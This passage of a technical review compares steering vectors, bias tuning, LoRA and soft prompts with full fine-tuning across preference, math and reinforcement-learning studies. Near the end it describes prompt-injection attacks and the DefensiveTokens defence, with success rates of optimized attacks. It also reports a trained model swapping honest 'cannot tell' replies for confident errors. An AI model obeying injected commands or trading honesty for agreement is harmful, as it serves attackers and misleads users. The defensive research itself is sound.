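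The experimenter advises treating the scores with caution, because run 6 seemed better than run 10 in actual use. Conversations 1,250 to 5,000 in the dataset also had more messages, shorter user messages and longer replies than later ones, so runs with more data also trained on different kinds of conversations, although shuffling in run 8 made no clear difference. The loss included the user's messages as well as the assistant's, so the vectors may have used part of their limited capacity to predict text that an assistant never writes.

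Run 10 is still informative. A hundred conversations of up to 256 tokens contain at most 25,600 tokens, which is far too little text to teach a model what an assistant is, so the steered model must have drawn most of its behavior from pretraining.

The post also concludes that post-training may mostly select and reinforce existing patterns. This experiment supports that conclusion less well, because the tasks were easy and no run fully fine-tuned the base model on the same conversations. In most runs, the vectors had magnitudes of about 0.5 or less, while the activations of the base and post-trained models were in the hundreds. The experimenter suspects that vector tuning and post-training work through very different mechanisms. If so, the vectors show what the base model can do, but not how Alibaba's post-training changed it.

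### Training on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard method for training a model on preference data, which consists of pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. It updates the model's weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to a steering vector. They had found that vectors computed from contrasting prompts did not always produce the intended behavior, so they trained one to widen the gap in probability between a reply that shows the target behavior and one that shows its opposite. They call the method bi-directional preference optimization, since adding or subtracting the vector at different strengths should increase or decrease the behavior.

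Later work on preferences mostly went back to computing vectors instead of training them. In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) took 100 preference pairs about math or code and computed the average difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers. They rescaled this vector to the length of a typical activation and added a fraction of it to the residual stream at one layer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72% to 82% for Llama 8B and from 75% to 77% for OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. The steered Llama 8B also beat the same model after DPO by about 10% on this benchmark. Computing the vector took 25 seconds, while DPO took 2,444 seconds.

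These scores come from the best settings in a grid search, which favors a method this sensitive to its settings. All the models got worse at full strength, and some got worse at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6. The vectors were much larger relative to the residual stream than those in the LessWrong experiment. Adding one large vector at a single layer seems to be safe only within a narrow range of strengths, and training many small vectors together may avoid this problem.

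Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested computed vectors for 36 writing preferences on two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors for bullet points, a formal tone or words in capitals worked well in both models. Vectors for rhyme, screenplay format or conditional sentences were among the least effective. Subbiah and colleagues note that devices like rhyme matter only in certain places, such as the ends of lines. Such devices, like the end of a turn, are hard to produce with a vector that is the same at every position.

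Many of the vectors also lost their effect when the task changed from answering short questions to writing summaries or emails. Combining two vectors lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combination, and with four vectors most methods no longer produced the traits at all. Alignment requires many traits at once, so this is a serious limitation for vectors computed one at a time, though vectors trained together on all the traits might not have it. These preference studies all started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't show whether preference training of per-layer vectors would align a base model.

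### Reinforcement learning on math problems

Sinii and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with full fine-tuning. For each problem, the model samples several solutions. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer inside a box, and 0 otherwise. Each solution's weight is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, and training makes the solution more or less likely in proportion to this weight. If 16 of 64 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 64 are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

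The model must solve some problems before training can improve it. Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 0.63% accuracy on GSM8K and sampled 64 solutions per problem. If its chance of success were the same on every problem, it would have found at least one correct solution to about a third of them at the start. The reward therefore reinforces solutions the model already produces, whether training updates 43,000 parameters or 1.5 billion.

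In their main experiment, they trained seven models on DeepScaleR, a dataset of math problems, and tested them on six benchmarks. By average score, the vectors recovered 95% to 107% of the gain from full fine-tuning for six of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered only 68%, raising the average from 3.9% to 9.1%, while full fine-tuning reached 11.5%. This model may have had less mathematical skill for the vectors to draw on than the Qwen models did.

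Sinii and colleagues present the results as a tighter upper bound on how many parameters this kind of reasoning training needs. They also report lower memory use and less communication. For Qwen2.5-14B, sending the updated parameters to the machines that sample solutions took 34 seconds per pass over the data instead of 52 minutes. Sampling takes the same amount of compute either way, and the training runs took 2.5 to about 120 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

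A separate set of runs used simpler data and added a comparison with LoRA. The models trained on either GSM8K (8,790 problems) or the harder MATH (12,000 problems). Each score below averages eight sampled solutions to each of 500 test problems. The last two columns give the share of the gain recovered, calculated from the scores.

| Training and test data | Model | Base | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA | Share, vectors | Share, LoRA |
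|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 78.91 | 73.84 | 76.49 | 94% | 97% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 86.49 | 79.89 | 85.41 | 88% | 98% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 76.49 | 70.36 | 74.24 | 92% | 97% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 | 85.41 | 100% | 91% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51 | 44.48 | 51.39 | 53.68 | 116% | 121% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73 | 70.44 | 65.27 | 69.35 | 88% | 97% |
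| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 27.39 | 22.05 | 24.32 | 80% | 88% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51 | 52.39 | 50.81 | 50.40 | 92% | 90% |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, for example, the share is

(73.84 − 0.63) / (78.91 − 0.63) = 73.21 / 78.28 = 93.5%

Training one vector in each of the 28 layers did nearly as well as updating every weight. The vectors also carried over to other data. After training on GSM8K, the same model scored 48.69% on MATH with vectors and 40.78% after full fine-tuning.

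### Base scores near zero

Qwen2.5-1.5B's base score of 0.63% on grade-school problems probably understates its ability, because some correct answers may have been marked wrong only for not being in a box. The main experiment supports this. On 500 MATH problems, the base versions of Qwen2.5 scored 0.9% with 1.5 billion parameters and 45.9% with 7 billion. After training their vectors, the two models scored 57.5% and 74.7%. The larger model's score was about 50 times the smaller one's before training and 1.3 times after. The smaller model is weaker, but since training tiny vectors closed most of the gap, the gap probably had more to do with format than ability.

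The share recovered depends on this base score. If a better prompt, with no training, brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 40% on GSM8K, the share for the vectors would be (73.84 − 40) / (78.91 − 40), or 87%. If the prompt brought it to 60%, the share would be 73%. These base scores are hypothetical, but they show how a large formatting gain that both methods capture can hide a difference in reasoning.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct avoids most of this problem because it starts at 66% on GSM8K. Its vectors matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K and recovered 92% of the gain on MATH. But Meta had already post-trained this model, so its results provide little evidence about how much of the full change from base model to assistant a vector could produce.

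### When full fine-tuning loses

In some cases, the vectors beat full fine-tuning, most clearly for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH (51.39% against 44.48%). Sinii and colleagues credit the regularizing effect of changing so few parameters, which is plausible, particularly for a model trained on one dataset and tested on another. But as with gain tuning on image questions, a lower score for full fine-tuning probably reflects the training run more than the method's capacity.

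Other results in the same paper suggest that this run was too weak. In the main experiment, full fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 58.4% on a 500-problem MATH test, 14 points higher than full fine-tuning on MATH itself. The vectors' scores differed by only six points between the two experiments (57.5% and 51.4%). Using 58.4% as the fully tuned score lowers the share that the vectors recovered on MATH from 116% to 88%. This correction is rough because the training data differed, but it brings the result into line with most of the others.

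The baselines in the main experiment look sounder. Sinii and colleagues list scores that other groups obtained by fully training the same base models, and most are close to their own. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the other groups' MATH scores were 58% and 59%. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, where full fine-tuning reached 77.3% in their run but 78.2% to 82.2% in other groups' runs, and 88.1% for a version trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The vectors' score of 74.7% recovers 92% of the gain from full fine-tuning when measured against their own run, but 79% when measured against 82.2%. Differences in data and prompts account for part of this gap, but how closely the vectors match full fine-tuning still depends on which group's result is the baseline.

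The uncertainty ranges in their main table come from repeating the evaluation three times, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

### What LoRA adds

LoRA often closes the gap that the vectors leave. The version that Sinii and colleagues used changes the matrix that maps each layer's MLP neurons to the stream. If h is the stream and m is the vector of neuron activations, the two methods compute

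vector: h′ = h + s

LoRA: h′ = h + B A m

where A reduces m to four numbers and B turns those four numbers into an addition to the stream. The addition depends on which neurons are active, so it differs from token to token, while s is always the same. Sinii and colleagues suspected that this constancy limits the vectors, and they take LoRA's success as confirmation.

The table only partly supports the claim that LoRA always closes the gap with full fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LoRA recovers 98% of the gain on GSM8K, and the vectors recover 88%. For Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, the vectors score 45.24%, LoRA 52.52% and full fine-tuning 52.12%. On MATH, however, LoRA leaves Llama-3.1-8B three points short. LoRA also has many more parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 32 × 4 × (4,096 + 14,336), or about 2.4 million, 18 times as many as the vectors. The comparison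 therefore can't separate the benefit of depending on the input from the benefit of having more parameters.

If the improvement comes from dependence on the input, then reinforcement learning changes something that a constant shift cannot reproduce. This could still be re-gating. A could read a feature that the base model already computes, such as "this step is finished", and B could write a direction that later layers already use. But the link between the two might be new, even though the vectors recover a high share of the gain. For the base models, the vectors miss 6% to 20% of the gain in most cases, and that part may come from post-training doing more than shifting thresholds.

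### Reading the vectors as words

To see what the vectors do, Sinii and colleagues compared each one with the rows of the unembedding matrix. A vector that points in nearly the same direction as the row for "because" makes that token more likely if later layers don't change its effect. For each layer, they took the 50 tokens whose rows were closest to the vector and asked OpenAI's o3 model to group them by topic.

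In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K, the layer 2 vector was close to programming terms and names of people and places. The layer 17 vector was close to words about correctness and confirmation, and the layer 30 vector was close to connectives such as "therefore" and "however". These associations suggest that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and links them in the late layers.

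The evidence for this reading is weak. They report no comparison with random vectors, and a model asked for the main topics of 50 tokens will usually find some. They also acknowledge that later layers transform whatever an early vector adds. Their later analysis of single vectors, including a test that simply starts each reply with the word "To", gives firmer evidence about the mechanism.

### Rewards without an answer key

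In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained bias vectors on the test problems themselves without the correct answers, a setup known as test-time reinforcement learning. They added a bias to the MLP output of all 28 layers of 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, 100,352 parameters in total. For each problem, the model samples 32 to 64 solutions, and each solution earns +1 if it agrees with the most common answer and −1 if it does not.

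Majority voting works when the correct answer is already the model's favorite. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one, G the number of samples and K the number of possible answers. If Δ is positive, Vakada and colleagues prove that

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−G Δ² / 2)

With five possible answers, 64 samples, and probabilities of 60% for the correct answer and 20% for the runner-up, the bound is 4 · exp(−5.12), or about 2%. If the gap Δ between the two probabilities is 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, the reward reinforces it. Because the method rewards the model only for agreeing with itself, it is a purer test of amplification than training with an answer key.

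The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs for each trained version. Voting means taking the most common of many answers, without any training. The LoRA has as many parameters as the biases, and both it and full fine-tuning use the same label-free reward. AI2D, LogicVista and MathVista contain questions about images, and MMAU contains questions about audio.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Voting | LoRA | Biases | Full fine-tuning |
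|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 45.9 | 73.4 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | AI2D | 73.6 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | LogicVista | 37.5 | 40.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | MathVista | 61.6 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMAU | 57.4 | 60.5 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

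The biases improved every score. Voting alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 27.5 points, compared with 30.8 for the biases, so the right answer was already the model's most common one on many problems it got wrong in a single attempt. Training mostly made the model give that answer on the first try. Voting explains much less of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (9.5 of 23.5 points).

LoRA did worse than the biases here, though it did better in most of the results on GSM8K and MATH. This LoRA had rank 1 and changed only the query matrices of 14 layers, while the one that Sinii and colleagues used had rank 4 and changed the MLP output of every layer. The location of the parameters seems to matter more than their number. Vakada and colleagues also trained the bias of one layer at a time, after measuring how much of the full training gradient fell on it. They did this for nine layers, each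 with a bias of 3,584 parameters. Ranking the layers by this measure gave nearly the same order as ranking them by final accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.92).

When the same methods were trained with the correct answers, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 77.0% to 87.9%, but the biases reached only 75.5%, no better than without labels. The biases recover 99% of the gain from full fine-tuning without labels, but only 73% with labels. One reason may be memorization, because training and testing used the same 500 problems, and billions of weights can store 500 answers more easily than 100,352 biases can. Labels may also let full fine-tuning learn solutions the model rarely finds by itself. A test on new problems could distinguish these explanations, but the held-out test covers only the biases. On 4,500 other MATH problems, the biases raised accuracy by 24.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and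 by 22.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their gain does not come from memorized answers.

A comparison of two bias vectors for Qwen2.5-7B offers stronger evidence that the frozen model determines what the vectors can achieve, because two dissimilar vectors fixed mostly the same errors. Vakada and colleagues trained one vector without labels on MATH-500 and the other on 40,000 labeled problems, reproducing the method of Sinii and colleagues. On the 500 test problems, both vectors fixed the same 129 of the base model's errors. The labeled vector fixed another 26 and the label-free one another 17. The vectors' overall cosine similarity was only 0.17 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and at the later depths that the researchers compared, their nearest tokens did not overlap. Some of the overlap in fixed errors would occur anyway, because easy problems are easier to fix by any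 method. The mismatch in tokens is another reason to doubt interpretations of such vectors based on their nearest tokens.

The image and audio results need more caution, because the models were already post-trained and the gains were only 3 to 6 points. Vakada and colleagues checked the results in detail and found that part of the improvement on AI2D came from answers in a format that the grading program could read. On LogicVista, the biases corrected 77 answers and made 47 correct ones wrong, and the changes followed no single pattern. On MathVista, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photo. Before this training, it had mostly replied that it could not tell. It got almost all of these questions wrong in both cases, but training replaced an honest reply with a confident error because the model's samples agreed on 0.

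About two-thirds of the audio gain came from the 15% of MMAU questions that ask how many words contain a certain stressed or unstressed sound. Accuracy on these questions rose by 15 points, but the model's explanations did not support its answers. It had apparently shifted to answering with smaller numbers, which happened to be right more often. On the other 847 questions, the gain was 1.4 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

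## Training only the embeddings of new tokens

A bias vector shifts every token's activations by the same amount, but a trained embedding affects a later token only to the extent that the later token attends to it. Trained embeddings could therefore suit an assistant better, because some of its behaviors, such as ending a turn, should happen only at certain points in the text.

### From a new row to a soft prompt

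A model stores its token embeddings in a table with one row of d numbers per vocabulary entry. Adding a special token means appending a row to this table and, if the model must be able to generate the token, another row to the unembedding matrix. Some researchers initialize the new rows with random numbers or the embeddings of ordinary words. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, added thousands of tokens for languages such as Amharic and Telugu, and initialized each new row to the average of the rows for the pieces the old vocabulary would have split that token into.

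Training then proceeds as usual, except that only the new rows change. With t for the new embeddings, x for the embedded input and y for the desired reply, gradient descent lowers

−log p(y | [t; x])

where [t; x] is the input with the new vectors in front. The error signal passes back through the whole frozen network to reach t, so training takes about as much computation per step as full fine-tuning does, although it stores far less. This is exactly how researchers train a soft prompt. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, describe their soft prompt as a fixed prompt of special tokens whose embeddings alone can change.

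Chat models use special tokens to mark turns. Typically, one token opens a turn, followed by the speaker's role (system, user or assistant) and the message, and another token closes the turn. Training only the embeddings of these tokens in a frozen base model amounts to training a soft prompt whose vectors sit at fixed places in the chat format.

Chat markers differ from the usual soft prompt, a single block at the start of the input, in ways that could matter. They recur in every turn, so the same vector has to work at many positions. One comes just before the assistant's reply. The model also has to generate the closing marker itself, which depends on that marker's row in the unembedding matrix.

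### Prompt tuning catches up as models grow

Lester and colleagues at Google called their method prompt tuning. They used T5, a model that reads text with one network and writes with another, in sizes up to 11 billion parameters. For each task in SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, they trained 100 vectors and froze the model's own parameters.

Prompt tuning scored well below full fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters, where the prompt had only 409,600 parameters. At that size, even a single trained vector gave strong results, and the starting values, which made a large difference in small models, no longer mattered. Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce a target behavior. This fits the idea that training a small set of parameters brings out abilities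 the model learned in pretraining, since a larger model should have learned more.

Prompt tuning also depended on the kind of text the frozen model had learned to produce. T5 learned in pretraining to fill gaps in text, and every target output began with a placeholder token. Lester and colleagues suspected that full fine-tuning could easily undo this pattern but a prompt could not, so they continued pretraining the model on ordinary text before freezing it. Without this step, several mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label on many tasks and scored zero on them. The 11-billion-parameter model did well with or without the extra pretraining.

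After training on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, prompt tuning scored 94.8 and full fine-tuning 94.9. On questions from textbooks, which neither method had trained on, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3. Full fine-tuning did slightly better on DROP, another set of Wikipedia questions (68.9 against 67.1). Freezing the model probably prevents some memorization, as in the BERT experiments with biases. All of these tasks have short answers, so the results don't show whether a soft prompt can change how a model writes a long reply or works through a problem.

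### Distilling reinforcement-learned models into soft prompts

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about long reasoning. In distillation, a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model. Here, each teacher is a model that developers had already improved with reinforcement learning, and its student is the same model just before that stage. The researchers sampled the teacher's answers, kept those that an automatic check found correct, and trained 256 vectors in the system message so that the frozen student would give the same answers.

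The most closely studied case is GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model derived from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. On a mix of competition problems and MATH questions, the student scored 76.53% alone and 89.67% with its prompt, while the teacher scored 90.21%. The prompt, with 737,280 parameters, closed 96% of the gap between student and teacher. A LoRA with about 10% more parameters closed 95.7%.

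They tried 23 combinations of model and task, including programming and multi-step work by software agents. The prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain in 22 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects, one student's score rose from 24.90% to 45.65%, compared with 44.05% for its teacher.

These figures are somewhat too favorable, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) and reported the one that scored best on the test. In an earlier run on the math task, the share peaked at 92.6% and dropped to 85.7% by the end of training. Some teachers also gained very little, which makes the shares unstable. One recovery of 200% comes from a student that improved by 5.2 points when its teacher had improved by 2.6.

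A second experiment always used the final checkpoint. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had only been instruction-tuned, and the teachers were four copies of that model, each improved with reinforcement learning in one field. The shares in the table are calculated from the scores.

| Field and test | Student | With its own prompt | Teacher | Share of the gain recovered | With all four prompts |
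|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (AIME 2024) | 55.94 | 80.89 | 81.77 | 97% | 80.47 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 58.61 | 64.67 | 66.92 | 73% | 64.67 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.38 | 49.24 | 50.44 | 80% | 57.77 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 42.71 | 66.71 | 67.33 | 97% | 68.42 |

The instruction-following prompt is the most relevant to alignment, and it recovered nearly all of the gain. That share may also be slightly inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the optimizer and its learning rate by their results on IFBench. The code and science prompts missed at least a fifth of the gain, but the gains there were smaller, so those shares are less precise.

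The last column shows the scores when they placed all four prompts together in the system message, without further training. Most scores barely moved, but the science score rose well above the science teacher's. Much of this gain came from the math prompt, since removing it lowered the science score by 6.5 points. The frozen student could evidently reason about science better than it did after reinforcement learning on science alone, as we would expect if training draws on skills the model already has.

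Combining the prompts worked much better than combining computed steering vectors, where adding a second vector weakened the intended traits. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompt in half of the training examples to prepare it for being combined with others. The combined prompts also raised the score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones, from 80.4 to 88.2. Zhang and colleagues warn that a frozen model with a prompt attached may still lose safety properties that they did not test.

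In all of these experiments, the student had already been instruction-tuned, and the prompts were trained on answers from a teacher whose weights had been updated by reinforcement learning. The results show that the frozen student can express nearly all of the teacher's improvement. They don't show whether training the embeddings alone could have produced that behavior without a teacher.

### How the math prompt works

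Zhang and colleagues looked inside the GPT-OSS case to find out what the 256 vectors do. The teacher, the student and the student with its prompt each answered 100 new problems twice. All three models then read the same answers, and at every position the researchers compared their predictions for the next token. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The share of the gap closed is

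1 − KL(teacher, student with prompt) / KL(teacher, student)

On the teacher's answers, the prompt lowered the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. Divergence is a stricter test than accuracy because two models can score equally well and still write very different solutions.

The prompt's largest effect was to make the student more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". Like the teacher, the student now questioned an intermediate result before moving on. Written instructions to do the same, put in place of the prompt, closed at most 2.1% of the gap. An instruction just to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%, so asking the model to check its work added almost nothing. The student could evidently write these checks, but ordinary words in the system message did not get it to do so.

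The prompt's vectors are hard to interpret directly. Zhang and colleagues started each one from the embedding of an ordinary token, and in six models that token was still the nearest word for 84% to 100% of the vectors after training. In the GPT-OSS prompt, the vectors hardly changed direction (a cosine similarity of 0.999 with their starting values), yet the untrained prompt closed only 2% of the gap. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the prompt's effect from the nearest words. Reading steering vectors as words has the same problem, but to a lesser degree.

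They also tested which tokens use the prompt. It can influence a response directly, when response tokens attend to it, or indirectly, when question tokens attend to it and response tokens then attend to the question. They blocked one route at a time on 60 of the answers and measured how much of the improvement in KL divergence remained.

| Tokens that may attend to the prompt | Share of the improvement kept |
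|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| Response tokens only | 80% |
| Input tokens only | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

Most of the effect comes from response tokens attending to the prompt during generation. The shares from the two routes add up to more than 100%, so the routes must overlap. In another test at layer 5, again with only response tokens attending to the prompt, the researchers replaced the information each token took from the prompt with the average over all response tokens. This reduced the share of the effect kept from 80% to 28%.

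That average is the same for every response token, like the contribution of an added bias vector. So at this layer, most of the effect depends on different response tokens getting different information from the prompt. This is closer to re-gating than to rescaling, because the frozen attention heads determine which part of the prompt matters at each step. The test covers one prompt in one model and has no confidence intervals, so the exact percentages could differ for other prompts or models.

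In a separate set of runs, longer prompts recovered more of the teacher's gain in accuracy, up to 256 vectors. Prompts of 2, 8, 32, 256 and 512 vectors recovered 51%, 74%, 90%, 93% and 88% of the gain, respectively. The two-vector prompt has 5,760 parameters.

### Reinforcement learning on the embeddings themselves

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, trained soft prompts without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on math problems with a reward for correct final answers. Two of their three models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, are true base models, so this experiment is more relevant to post-training than the distillation results.

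Xu and colleagues wanted to make a model explore more. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers to a problem more alike, so the average answer improves, but the chance that at least one of several answers is correct improves much less or even falls. They trained two soft prompts, which they call prefixes, for each model. One started from written advice to set up equations and manipulate them exactly, and the other from advice to split the problem into cases. Each prefix has about two dozen vectors, one for each token of the advice it started from.

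They also added a reward for diversity. A small classifier reads each answer and guesses which prefix produced it, and the reward rises when the guess is easy:

reward = correctness + 0.01 · log q(prefix | problem, answer)

where q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the right prefix. Both prefixes therefore have to lead to correct answers, but by recognizably different routes.

The table gives average accuracy over four answers to each problem. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. "Starting text" is the written advice before any training. The results in the last three columns all come from training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards each answer relative to others for the same problem.

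| Model | Test | Base | Starting text | Trained prefixes | Trained prefixes with diversity reward | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GSM8K | 59.70 | 53.49 | 71.97 | 76.14 | 86.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | 30.00 | 27.50 | 43.45 | 50.45 | 59.80 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | IFEval | 26.94 | 28.97 | 31.93 | 30.64 | 29.25 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSM8K | 55.44 | 56.16 | 60.90 | 64.18 | 76.95 |
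| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 33.65 | 33.60 | 40.20 | 41.00 | 65.30 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | 27.26 | 30.87 | 33.60 | 30.59 | 31.24 |

Without the diversity reward, the prefixes recovered about 45% of the gain from full training on both math tests in the smaller model, and 21% to 25% in the larger one. With it, they recovered 61% and 69% in the smaller model and 41% and 23% in the larger. These shares are well below the 80% or more that one bias vector per layer usually recovered under reinforcement learning, and they don't grow with model size as prompt tuning's results did on SuperGLUE. A prefix of two dozen vectors may be too short, or it may be hard to find good embeddings with reinforcement learning even where they exist. The distillation results make the second explanation plausible, since 32 vectors recovered 90% of the gain when trained on a teacher's answers. But that student had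 already been instruction-tuned, and both explanations may be true.

The prefixes compared better with full training, particularly in the smaller model, when a problem counted as solved if at least one of four answers was correct. By this measure, the smaller model solved 69.2% of the MATH-500 problems both with the diversity reward and after full training, up from 52% for the base model. The larger model solved 67.2% with the diversity reward and 74.2% after full training, up from 58.6%. This comparison slightly favors the prefixes, because their four answers come from two different prompts. When Xu and colleagues sampled more than four answers from the smaller model, the prefixes did better than full training. Full training also cost three to six times as much.

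Some of their other comparisons are unreliable. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training the prefixes raised the share of AMC competition problems with at least one correct answer by only one point, from 68.22% to 69.22%. They report a rise from 46.04%, but that is the score after full training, not the base model's score. Full training also cut the 4-billion-parameter model's AMC score from 54.13% to 16.76%, which suggests something went wrong in that run.

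### DefensiveTokens against prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in outside text that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it instead of the user's request. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five new special tokens to prevent this in four instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the Llama models, the five embeddings total 20,480 parameters. Developers can put the tokens before the input when security matters. Leaving them out restores the original model exactly.

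The training data was 51,000 instructions. Half were left unchanged, and the others contained an injected command that the model should ignore. Chen and colleagues had the undefended model write the target replies, so that training would change how it handled injections without changing its style.

They compared the tokens with other defenses. Some only add text to the input, such as a reminder not to follow commands in the data. Others retrain the model, either by updating all of its weights or with LoRA, using the same training loss as the tokens (StruQ) or preference optimization (SecAlign). The table shows results for the reminder, the tokens and the retrained versions, averaged over the four models. Attack success is the percentage of attacks that work, so lower is better. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary instructions on which a judge model rates the reply above GPT-4 Turbo's.

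| Defense | Win rate | Success of simple injections | Success of optimized attacks | Success in agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 74.6 | 95.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reminder | 27.4 | 58.5 | 97.9 | 33.3 |
| Five DefensiveTokens | 29.7 | 1.7 | 48.8 | 5.2 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 29.6 | 0.7 | 38.4 | 1.5 |
| StruQ, all weights | 28.1 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 0.6 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 28.7 | 0.6 | 37.4 | 2.0 |

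The five tokens are nearly as effective as retraining against simple injections, with almost no loss of quality. On the largest benchmark, which has 31,000 examples, 0.24% of attacks succeed with the tokens, compared with 0.20% to 0.51% for the retrained models.

A harder test is an optimized attack, in which the attacker sees the model and its DefensiveTokens and searches for a string of characters that makes the injected command succeed. Chen and colleagues' description of the tokens as slightly weaker than retraining understates the difference in some models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 37.5% of these attacks worked against the tokens, compared with 1.9% to 4.8% against the three retrained versions. For Falcon3-7B-Instruct, however, 59.4% worked against the tokens, fewer than against either LoRA version (73.1% and 81.7%). On average, about half of the attacks still work, so DefensiveTokens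 cannot be the only protection against a determined attacker.

In other experiments by Chen and colleagues, one token was enough to defend both Llama models. In Falcon3, one token left 70% of the simple injections working and five left 5%. They also trained the tokens with SecAlign's preference loss, which penalizes the wrong reply as well. One token trained this way stopped every simple injection in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but cut the win rate from 29.1 to 18.7, while a LoRA trained with the same loss kept it at 27.5. They conclude that a few new embeddings cannot learn this harder objective. This is a concern for alignment, where preference training is a standard step.

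Position mattered even more. With one token at the end of the input, the win rate fell to 10.7, and with five to 5.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens at the start have more influence because they can attend to everything that follows. In a left-to-right model, later tokens attend to earlier ones, but tokens at the start can still affect how the model reads the whole input. A chat format has a marker just before the reply, where the trained tokens gave the lowest win rates.

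Chen and colleagues found that the trained embeddings are about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, with absolute values that sum to 4,332 on average, compared with 34. They take this as a sign that no ordinary words could do the same job. But most of the size probably comes from the starting values. Each embedding started as 4,096 draws from a standard normal distribution, whose absolute values sum to about 3,270. The size may still help, because each layer adds an output of ordinary size, which changes a very large vector only slightly, so later tokens may attend to nearly the same vector at every layer. Five tokens that started from the small embedding of a space stopped almost as many injections (2.4% worked, against 0.5%) but lowered the win rate a little more.

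In related work, *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) adjusts the embeddings of the user's own words for each prompt until OpenAI's moderation service rates the model's reply as harmless, usually within two steps. This eliminated nearly all flagged replies in five instruction-tuned models. The changes were so small that every embedding still had its original word as the nearest one. Because the same service guides the changes and judges the result, the replies may be less harmless than their scores indicate. Still, tiny changes to the input embeddings can evidently switch a model between complying and giving a safe answer, both of which it had already learned in post-training.

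### Chat markers in practice

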